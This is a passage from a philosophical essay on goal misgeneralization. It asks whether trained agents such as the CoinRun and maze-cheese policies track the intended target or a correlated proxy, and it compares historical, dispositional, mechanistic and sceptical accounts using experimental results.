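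In CoinRun, only touching the coin earned a reward, and training strengthened whatever led to reward. On the historical view, the agent's habit of running right exists because it used to take the agent to coins. When the agent runs past a displaced coin, it resembles the frog with the pellet. It is following the same habit in a place where the habit no longer serves the purpose for which training preserved it.

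This account is attractive because it explains what is wrong with the agent's behaviour. On the historical view, the process that produced the agent supplies the standard it fails to meet, whereas on the dispositional view that standard has to come from the designers.

On an early definition by Larry Wright, from 1976, Z is the function of X if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it results in Z. Let X be the habit of running right and Z be reaching the coin. In the test levels, the habit is still there because it led to coins, but it no longer reliably results in reaching one. So on this definition the habit has no function in the levels where we want to say it misfires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this problem with malfunction, and later theories of this kind drop Wright's requirement that X still results in Z.

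The historical view is strongest where training did separate the cues and the policy followed the proxy anyway. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, for example, the agent kept using location as a proxy even though the cheese was often not in the corner itself during training. Since training rewarded reaching the cheese, it makes sense to describe the agent's behaviour as a malfunction.

### Can selection distinguish cues that never separated?

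In the original CoinRun training, the agent received every reward for reaching the coin just as it reached the wall at the end of the level. Only the coin was a cause of the reward, because the game's code would have given no reward if someone had removed the coin and left the wall. This was true even though nobody ever removed either, so the fact that they always occurred together does not rule out that selection favoured one over the other.

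This seems right, but it only identifies which outcome earned the reward, not which cue the agent responded to. In training, an agent that looked for the wall would have touched just as many coins as one that looked for the coin. "The agent runs right because this took it to coins" is true, but it doesn't establish what in the image guided the agent.

The rival versions of teleosemantics therefore give different answers about CoinRun, much as they do about the frog. A theory like Millikan's, which starts from the benefit, favours the coin. A theory like Neander's favours the features that the agent's internal state responded to in training, which may well have been signs of the right-hand end. Martínez's proposal suggests the whole cluster of coin, wall and end that the level generator kept together, which is neither the target nor the proxy. Anyone who wants to settle the question by history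 must first choose among these theories, and this agent's history does not help with that choice.

Training history can do even less to settle which cue an image classifier tracks. A training program compares the classifier's output with a stored label. If a person wrote the labels by looking at T, then T at least helped to cause them. If a program generated T, P and the label together, neither cue caused the label, and only the designers' intention makes T the target. A function based on that intention only restates what we already knew the designers wanted.

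### Identical weights with different histories

A small change to CoinRun shows what the historical view implies. Suppose a second game gives 10 points for reaching the spot where the coin lies in training, whether or not a coin is there, and then ends the episode. On the original levels, both games give every run the same reward at the same time. If researchers train one agent on each game with the same random seed, the two training runs will be identical, and the agents will end up with the same weights.

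A historical view that starts from the reward implies that one agent tracks coins and the other tracks a location. When the coin is moved, both agents still run to the end of the level. On this view, the coin-tracking agent is making a mistake while the other is succeeding, even though no test of the agents could reveal the difference.

Supporters of teleosemantics can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they tend to agree that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their thoughts are about. But the point limits how useful the historical view is for predicting how a policy will behave in a new building or a new game, because people can ignore the difference between the two agents without losing predictive accuracy.

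A similar point applies to Donald Davidson's Swampman, a creature with no relevant history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of a human being. On classical teleosemantics, the duplicate's brain states are about nothing, even though it behaves like anyone else. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he can acquire it by learning from feedback. A frozen policy can't do this because it no longer learns. If a random number generator happened to produce the CoinRun agent's weights, the resulting policy would run to the end of every level but, on Shea's account, would represent nothing.

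Historical theories also need a rule for how far back to look. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that were for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection. This matters for agents such as Brown and Young's, which were trained first on one goal and then on another. If only recent selection counts, the later goal fixes their function, although the earlier goal still affected what they did.

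### What drives the process inside

The mechanistic view is that a policy tracks whichever cue drives the process that produces its actions. The best argument for this view comes from policies that behave identically, such as one that always heads for the right-hand end and one that looks for the coin whenever an image resembles its training data. If someone asks which cue the second policy used in a particular training level, "the coin" seems to be the correct answer, and neither the policy's responses to other levels nor its reward history makes that answer correct.

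To apply this view, researchers have to find out which cues a network uses. They often start by checking what information about each cue is present in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this for cues that matched perfectly in training. They trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. For example, all triangles were red and all trapezoids orange, so shape and colour predicted the label equally well. They then froze the network and trained a single linear layer to predict each feature from the network's activations.

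One of the two features was always much easier to decode than the other. When colour and shape matched, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the network AlexNet, and shape considerably less so. When shape and texture matched, shape was easier to decode. The order was the same in a second design, ResNet-50, and before any training. Training sometimes reduced the information about the feature that was harder to decode. In AlexNet, after training on matched shape and colour, shape was harder to decode from two of the layers than it had been in the untrained network.

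The evidence does not establish that these networks tracked colour, for two reasons. First, colour was perfectly decodable from one layer of the *untrained* AlexNet, which was not using colour for anything, so decodability alone does not show use. Second, the measurement depended on images that separate the cues. If shape and colour had matched perfectly in the decoders' images as well, a decoder for one would have worked equally well for the other, and their scores would have been the same. Looking inside the network therefore still required inputs unlike the training data.

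### Newer evidence about the losing cue

*Representation biases* (2025) gives further reason for caution about inferring a network's cue from its most prominent activity. It describes a small network with separate outputs for an easy and a hard feature of its input, so the network has to compute both. Most of its units respond to the easy feature, and even in units that carry information about the hard one, the easy one tends to explain more of the activity. A common method for comparing networks makes this network look very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. A researcher who relied on such measures could overlook the hard feature, even though one of the network's two outputs depends on it.

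The opposite mistake is to conclude from a network's outputs that it has learned nothing about a cue. In a test that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. They found that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and that replacing the vehicle made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task with a spectral analysis, which ranks components of what a network has learned and treats the top-ranked ones as its most important features. This analysis indicates that networks generally do learn about the vehicle. The original networks still tracked the digit, judged by their behaviour when the cues were separated, but the later result suggests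 that they may also have learned something about the vehicle that did not affect their outputs.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an explanation of why the simpler cue usually wins. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which has two parts:

total length = L(rule) + n × c(rule),

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, n is the number of examples, and c is the number of bits per example needed to describe what the rule leaves unexplained.

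Suppose the proxy rule takes 100 bits to describe and the target rule takes 800. If the cues always match, the two rules explain the examples equally well, so the proxy rule gives a total description 700 bits shorter however many examples there are. If the proxy instead gives the wrong label in 2% of examples, recording these exceptions adds about 0.14 bits per example, and the target rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 5,000 examples. Marty and colleagues report that neural networks went through the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors on a partly synthetic benchmark. On this theory, more training data of the same kind would never move a learner off a simpler proxy that perfectly matches the target. The theory predicts which rule the learner ends up with, but it does not rule out that the learner retains information about the other cue.

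### The agent that ran through the wall

CoinRun illustrates why it matters which internal process we examine. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic's value estimates depended on by comparing them across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no significant effect. The researchers also measured how sensitive the estimates were to each part of the image, and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

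In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. If the actor had also favoured that position, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran through every time.

A researcher who had looked only at the critic might have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. Someone who thinks the agent's dispositions settle the question can fairly reply that the critic does not choose actions. It is not part of the frozen policy, so researchers can delete it when training ends and the agent will play every level exactly as before.

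I think this corrects careless uses of the mechanistic view but doesn't refute it, because a mechanist should care only about the process that produces the actions.

The critic is part of the agent's history because its estimates shaped the actor's training, so there is one more candidate under the historical view. The game rewarded the coin, the critic learned to assign high value to the wall, and the resulting actor moves right.

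### Place and turning direction in rats

Psychologists faced the problem of matched cues long before anyone trained neural networks to play games. Suppose a rat always enters a cross-shaped maze from the south and finds food in the west arm. It might learn to go to that place or to turn left, and its behaviour in training fits both. To find out which it learned, experimenters start the rat from the north. A rat that goes to the west arm is called a "place learner", and one that turns left, into the east arm, is called a "response learner".

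Edward Tolman, who designed mazes of this kind in the 1940s, described place and response learning as two "dispositions" that a rat may acquire. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the long dispute that followed over which was more basic. Either can dominate, depending on factors such as the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, combined the probe test with brain injections. Their rats had four training trials a day for 14 days, always from the same start box, with a single probe trial from the opposite box on Day 8 and another on Day 16. Three minutes before each probe, the experimenters injected either salt water or 2% lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences tissue, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides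 of the brain.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | place | response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | place | place |

With salt water, the rats changed from place learning to response learning as training went on. The important result came on Day 16, when the caudate nucleus injection sent rats that would otherwise have repeated the turn to the place where the food had been. They had kept their knowledge of the place after it stopped controlling their choices. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes the place strategy as "un-masked" by the injection.

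Silencing the hippocampus on Day 8 removed the dominant strategy but did not bring out the other one, and the rats showed no preference. Removing one strategy therefore reveals a second only if the animal has already learned it. In a later experiment, Packard injected the neurotransmitter glutamate after early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus were mostly still place learners on Day 16, and rats that received it in the caudate nucleus were mostly response learners as early as Day 8.

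### Hidden capacities and internal interventions

An untreated rat on Day 16 makes its usual turn when the cues separate. On the dispositional view, it tracks the turn. A mechanist can agree, since the caudate nucleus is in control. The remaining dispute is over how to describe the rat's knowledge of the place. We might say that part of the rat still tracks the place, or that the rat could track it but currently does not.

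If any stored information counted as tracking, the untrained AlexNet would track colour. It is more reasonable to require that the information can guide behaviour once its competitor is removed. The rat meets this requirement. Lidocaine silences tissue and cannot supply the food's location, so the rat must have known it already. Similarly, researchers found channels that track the cheese in the maze-running network, although the agent does not always go to it. Decoding a feature with a newly trained layer is weaker evidence, because the new layer may do something the network itself never does.

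A defender of dispositions may reply that the rat has one more disposition, to go to the place when its caudate nucleus is silenced. Internal interventions would then be further conditions under which to observe behaviour, like moving the coin. But moving the coin gives the same policy a new input, whereas silencing part of a network changes the function from inputs to actions. Boghossian objected on similar grounds to imagining a person with an enormous brain, because the answers would belong to a different brain.

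A defender of the dispositional view who counts only responses to inputs must accept that the policy that checks for training levels and the policy that always heads right track the same thing, and that the rat's knowledge of the place has no bearing on what it tracks. If the defender also counts responses to internal interventions, the two policies differ, because disabling the part that locates the coin would disrupt only the policy that checks. But the dispositional view then includes most of what made the mechanistic view distinctive. It also needs a limit on which interventions count, since enough changes to the weights can turn one network into any other of the same design. That limit would have to allow silencing a region but exclude retraining, and the policy's inputs and outputs do not show where to set it.

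## The view that there is no fact about which cue is tracked

People who appeal to dispositions, training history or inner mechanism disagree about what makes a policy track one cue and not another, but they all assume that something does, which sceptics doubt. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either in behaviour or inside a network. In their view, someone who states a system's goal is only reporting how well a formal model fits the system, and several models may fit equally well. Their argument about goals in general applies directly to the claim that the CoinRun agent was going for the right-hand end.

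### Goals at any grain

Their main target is a measure from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A policy is goal-directed with respect to that function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it optimizes the function. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction for an imperfect cheese-seeker gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The mouse's score is the advantage of this prediction over a guess of one half:

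0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Suppose the cheese always lies on a yellow plate. "Get the cheese" and "get whatever is on the yellow plate" make the same prediction in every trial, so both score 0.19. An experimenter could take the cheese off the plate, but Rajcic and Søgaard think a similar problem would remain. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or only to claim it for later. More generally, a goal can be described by a list of propositions, S = {p₁, …, pₙ}, and adding another proposition gives a more specific goal, S′. They argue that without precise definitions of the goals it is very hard to distinguish a system directed towards S from one directed towards S′, and that such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

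Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside the system solves the problem. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. To test the internal approach, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to identify the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights contained no information about the task. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the second classifier's inductive bias may explain the failure, although linear and non-linear versions both failed. A frozen network's weights also determine all its responses, so any difference in behaviour between two networks must come from their weights, even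 if a classifier cannot detect it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, provide stronger evidence that internal measures do not single out one description. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. They then searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone, and found 85 perfect ones. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Larger networks generally had more explanations, and choosing the simplest still left more than one.

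However, in all 45,543 explanations the output depends on both inputs, since otherwise they could not reproduce "exclusive or". They differ in the steps between input and output. The result is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single correct algorithm inside a network, but it does not show that there is no fact about which cues the network uses.

### How many rules fit the data

Counting the candidate rules makes the sceptic's case more precise. Suppose that k yes-or-no cues are always either all present or all absent in training. As in the small table for two cues, training determines the response to only two of the 2^k combinations, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the training data perfectly.

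| Matched cues | Possible combinations | Unseen combinations | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 32 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

An experimenter who separates T from P may leave a third cue, C, tied to P. The tests then cover only two new combinations, T alone and P with C. Suppose the policy responds no to T alone and yes to P with C. Four combinations remain untested, so 2^4 = 16 of the original 64 rules still fit, even though the policy seems to follow P and not T.

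Only four of these 16 rules ignore T completely: P, C, P-or-C and P-and-C. The other 12 include the majority rule, which gives yes when at least two of the three cues are present. P and C agree in both tests, so they determine the majority. When they differ, the majority rule's response follows T. An experimenter who concluded from these tests that T makes no difference to the policy could therefore be wrong.

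Something similar happened in CoinRun, where the end wall and the right-hand direction stayed tied together until the test with the permeable wall.

Eliminating every rival rule by testing alone quickly becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. With 20 cues, there are 1,048,574 unseen combinations. Five tests would be enough if we could assume that the policy follows exactly one of the 20 cues, because each test can roughly halve the list of candidates. But the training data do not justify this assumption, which excludes almost all the rules that fit them.

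### Coin in some levels, right-hand end in the rest

The count covers only rules built from cues that somebody has listed. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how easy it is to invent more. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents his problem with emeralds, where "grue" means green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far was both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

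*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains that Goodman asked why we regard some statements as "projectible", or fit to extend to new cases, and reject others that have the same support. He was not asking what justifies predictions about the future in general.

We can invent a similar candidate for CoinRun: "the right-hand end in every level that anyone has tested, and the coin in all the rest". An agent that runs past every displaced coin fits this description. Testing it on another level cannot rule the description out, because that level then counts as tested.

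This invented description does not show that there is no fact about which cue the policy tracks, because a frozen policy has a definite disposition in each untested level, just as an emerald will be either green or blue in 2030. If the agent would run past the coin in those levels too, the description is false, even if nobody ever checks.

Kowalenko (2003) argues in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that appealing to dispositions does not solve the problem so easily. He treats Goodman's riddle and Kripke's puzzle about "plus" as versions of one difficulty, that more than one curve passes through the same set of points. We infer dispositions from particular events, ignoring some exceptions as departures from ideal conditions, and this inference is itself a kind of curve-fitting. The dispositional reply therefore relies on the procedure that the sceptic has questioned.

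His argument works well against the claim that an agent is "disposed to go to the right-hand end", because that claim summarizes many runs and someone has to decide which exceptions to disregard. It has less force against a claim about how a frozen network responds to one particular image, since anyone with the weights can compute the response. The difficult step is using a collection of such responses to identify which cue the network tracks.

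We usually take this step by preferring familiar properties. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), W. V. Quine tried to explain why this works for people by appealing to evolution, since a sense of similarity that led to good predictions would have helped our ancestors survive. Artificial networks do not share that history, and they can respond to features that people find incomprehensible. A cue that seems contrived to us may therefore best describe what a network tracks.

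### The agent that preferred a yellow gem

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a good example of an unexpected cue. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so colour and shape always went together. In the test mazes, the agent chose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. They described this as generalizing in favour of colour over shape.

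Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to examine this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first found a problem with the images. The game draws its mazes at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent received a version reduced to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the reduction made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects remained visible, they were only one to four coloured pixels. The original red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

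For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the two objects disappear independently, and the agent goes to the only object it can see or chooses at random if it sees neither. An agent with no preference would then reach the gem first about 65% of the time, and one that always preferred the gem about 85%. The disappearing line could therefore have exaggerated the agent's preference for the gem, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

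Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the problem by building simpler mazes of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. This also cut the training time for each agent from 40 hours to about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and still navigated well.

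When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, although others still preferred the gem. Someone who had run only this version of the test might have concluded that many of the agents tracked shape more than colour.

### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking for brightness in either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. The original test for colour and shape did not account for these two cues.

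An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see a red line on a black background, but it can see a yellow gem and a green line. If agents differ in whether they rely on this channel, those that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between the red and green lines, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56).

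The channel explanation is therefore incomplete. It also doesn't explain why an agent that relies on the green channel would choose a green line over a yellow gem, since both are equally bright in that channel. Shape may determine the choice in such cases.

Some individual agents fit the explanation poorly. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both shape and colour, with shape mattering more. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels. Agent-439 was the only highly capable one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2505 was also highly capable but had no colour preference.

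Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background. Since only the red channel contained the line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to generalize correctly. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

The case gives sceptics some support, because for many agents the answer to "colour or shape?" depended on which colours the experimenters used. Brown and Young used different networks, images and colours, and their agents usually generalized by shape more than by colour, so neither result is a general rule about maze agents.

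However, agents trained with the same goal, design and procedure but different seeds behaved differently in the same test levels. Some chose the red line and others the green one. A sceptic has to accept that these agents have different dispositions, but can still dispute whether any particular description of the difference, such as "this agent tracks the green channel", is more than a convenient summary.

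### What further tests can settle

The most direct reply to the sceptic is that further tests can separate further candidates. This is how Ramanauskas and Şimşek got from "colour" to particular channels. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves a strong result of this kind. An experimenter watches an agent behave optimally in a series of environments, and can freely choose how the agent's actions move it between a fixed set of states. The number of experiments needed to recover the agent's reward function as fully as possible is small and grows only logarithmically.

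Amin and Singh regard the two remaining ambiguities as superficial. First, experiments cannot determine the scale of the rewards or any constant added to all of them, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Second, experiments cannot rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent might do anything.

But the proof assumes a fixed set of states, so the sceptic's problem about grain returns. If the experimenter's states treat the wall and the right-hand edge as one place, no experiment within the scheme can separate them. The proof also assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that identifying a goal in this way also requires the agent to observe everything relevant and generalize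 perfectly to new environments. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

The agent's model of its environment is also unknown. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that many pairings of a goal with a model are consistent with the same behaviour, and that behaviour alone is not enough to recover both without further assumptions. An agent that runs past a displaced coin might be seeking the end of the level, or it might be seeking the coin using a model in which coins are always at the end.

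Arghal and colleagues try to reduce this ambiguity by combining behaviour with internal evidence. They had a language model navigate to a goal square in a grid, and trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. However, changing activations in a single layer did not reliably change the model's moves, so the researchers have not established that the model was using the map.

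### Simpler and more predictive candidates

Another reply is that the candidates are not equally good. Counting 16,384 rules for four cues treats them as equally likely, but a neural network may be much more likely to learn some than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tests this on rules of the same kind, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible rules, and networks with random weights are strongly biased towards simple ones. The strength of the bias depends on how widely the weights are spread. With a wide spread, each simple rule is still more likely than each complex one, but there are so many complex rules that the networks mostly compute those.

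Goodman replied to appeals to simplicity that what counts as simple depends on our language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which means blue before 2030 and green afterwards, would have to define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, and would find our word the complicated one. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* suggests that people who choose basic concepts that fit the world poorly should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. This is sensible advice, but we cannot use it to identify the right concepts in advance.

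The form of a network's inputs makes the choice of language in which we judge simplicity less arbitrary. "Bright in the green channel" is simple for a network that receives the channels separately, whereas people find "yellow" simpler. But from a network's bias towards simple rules we can infer only which rule it will probably learn. A particular network may still have learned an unlikely one, as Agent-439 seems to have done.

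We can also compare candidates by how well they predict. Brown and Young summarized each agent with 24 scores, one per object, and these scores predicted well. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history by simulating how a few underlying variables change during training. Invented candidates like "the coin in untested levels" do not give such a compact and successful summary.

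Two goals can still tie on predictive success. Suppose an agent has to choose between the coin and the right-hand end, and goes to the end 90% of the time. On the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize, it scores about 0.37 both for the goal of reaching the end and for the goal of reaching the coin, because the measure gives full credit to a policy that reliably does the opposite of what a goal requires. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could make the score negative in such cases. This would distinguish seeking the coin from avoiding it, but "avoid the coin" and "go to the end" would still tie until the experimenters added somewhere else to go.

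Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings. They deny that the measures reveal an objective property of the system. The sceptic is right that the policy does not determine which candidate, class of levels and way of scoring predictions we use. But once we have specified these, how well the candidate predicts the policy is an objective matter. Similarly, a map can fit a coastline well or badly at a given scale, although no scale is the correct one.

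### A question between two named cues

The problem of grain is less serious if we ask only about two named cues. There can be a fact about whether the agent went for the coin or for the right-hand end even if there is no fact about exactly which feature of the right-hand end it went for. Both "move right" and "move to the wall" implied that the CoinRun agent was not mainly pursuing the coin, so this was clear before anyone had separated the two.

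This works only if the names are as specific as the test. "It preferred the yellow gem to the red line" still describes the behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agent well. "It preferred colour to shape" also covers green lines, and many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained did not make the same choice when the line was green. A conclusion about colour and shape in general requires tests with more than one pair of objects.

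A policy may also depend on both of two named cues, even when it is clear which one it followed in a test. All 16 rules that survived the test of T against P respond to P with C and not to T alone, but 12 of them still use T in other combinations.

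## The view that a policy tracks several cues, by degree or by circumstance

In a cue-conflict test, the target and the proxy call for different responses. An experimenter can repeat such a test many times, for example by moving the coin away from the end of the level in a thousand different levels. The result is easy to describe if the agent nearly always follows the same cue. But the agent may follow the target in some tests and the proxy in others, which we can call a mixed verdict.

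A mixed verdict is compatible with a frozen policy having definite dispositions, but it counts against expecting those dispositions to pick out a single cue. How we should describe the policy instead depends on what produced the mixture.

### Random choice, fixed weighting and switching

Suppose an agent goes to the target in 70% of tests. It might choose at random, with the same 70% chance in every test. It might give each cue a fixed weight, so that both always attract it and the stronger pull usually wins. Or it might switch between cues, so that some circumstance determines which one it follows and the other has no effect.

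Running the same level more than once helps distinguish these policies. If the agent has a 70% chance of going to the target in every level, two runs of the same level will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If a strict rule sends it to the target in 70% of levels and to the proxy in the rest, two runs will always agree. With a fixed weighting, two runs will usually agree in levels where one cue is much stronger and often disagree where the cues are evenly matched.

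Researchers often describe a weighting with the logistic rule. If the target has score a in a particular test and the proxy has score b, then

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in the target's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

Now suppose the experimenter makes the proxy one point more attractive. Under a fixed weighting, this reduces the gap by one point in all circumstances. An agent that chose the target 88% of the time now chooses it 73% of the time, and one that chose it 73% of the time now chooses it 50% of the time. The drops differ in percentage points, but the odds of choosing the target fall by the same factor. Under a switching rule, the same change has no effect where the agent is following the target, although it may have an effect elsewhere.

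To detect switching, an experimenter has to vary a cue's strength in more than one circumstance and compare its effect on the odds. Showing that the agent's choice depends on the circumstances isn't enough, because a fixed weighting also predicts this.

### A maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to it in some mazes and headed for the corner in others.

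The researchers generated 10,000 mazes and ran the agent once in each. They kept the mazes that had a "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner, and discarded those with the cheese in the training block. This left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right equally often.

Mini and colleagues then fitted a logistic model to features of the mazes and tested it on mazes that they had held back. It reached an accuracy of 82.4% using three distances:

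- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was greater. This is good evidence that the agent was not choosing at random with the same chance in every maze, because then no feature of the maze would have helped to predict the result.

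Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts. However, their model adds up the three distances with fixed weights, so it would also succeed if the cheese always attracted the agent, but less from farther away. They did not test whether the effect of one distance changes with the circumstances, a test that would distinguish switching from weighting. The model also predicted wrongly in 17.6% of mazes, and with only one run per maze, we can't tell whether chance or some overlooked feature was responsible.

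The distance from the cheese to the corner contributed most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, whereas leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance from the decision square is the most surprising of the three, because cheese just behind a wall may still be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. Their results for other agents only partly support this. Across 13 agents with training regions of different sizes, the straight-line distance had no weight in the model in three cases and the opposite sign in one. Greater values of the other two distances always made the agent less likely to reach the cheese.

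In some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so the share of runs in which it missed the cheese (28.6%) overstates how often it followed the proxy. Telling whether a miss was a choice or a failure is a separate problem.

### Changing the cheese's location inside the network

About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 whose activity marked the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those 11 with activity from another maze to check whether the channels affected the agent's behaviour.

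In a test on 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference indicates that the channels influenced the agent largely through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information the agent uses.

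A broader measure gave weaker results. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the other maze was chosen at random and 0.88% when its cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The agent has no real choice at many of these squares, which may partly explain why the effect looks small.

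The researchers could also attract the agent to a place by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, in a single channel. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. The agent therefore treated an artificial cheese signal much as it treated real cheese, following it in some places and ignoring it in others.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. If the network combined the two cues in a simple weighted sum, we would expect both interventions to have an effect. But subtracting the change often had the same result as hiding the cheese, and adding a second copy of the signal may not affect an agent that already sees the cheese.

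They made a similar adjustment for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go there. Combining it with the subtraction for the cheese produced both effects at once. This suggests that the network processes the two cues at least partly separately, but it does not show whether the agent weighs them or switches between them.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young's experiments allow a stronger test of fixed weighting, because each agent met the same objects in many combinations. The 24 objects, in four colours and six shapes, made 276 pairs. Of the original 108 agents, 12 had trained on one goal and 96 on two goals in succession. A later analysis added 190 agents whose training also included unrewarded objects, for a total of 298.

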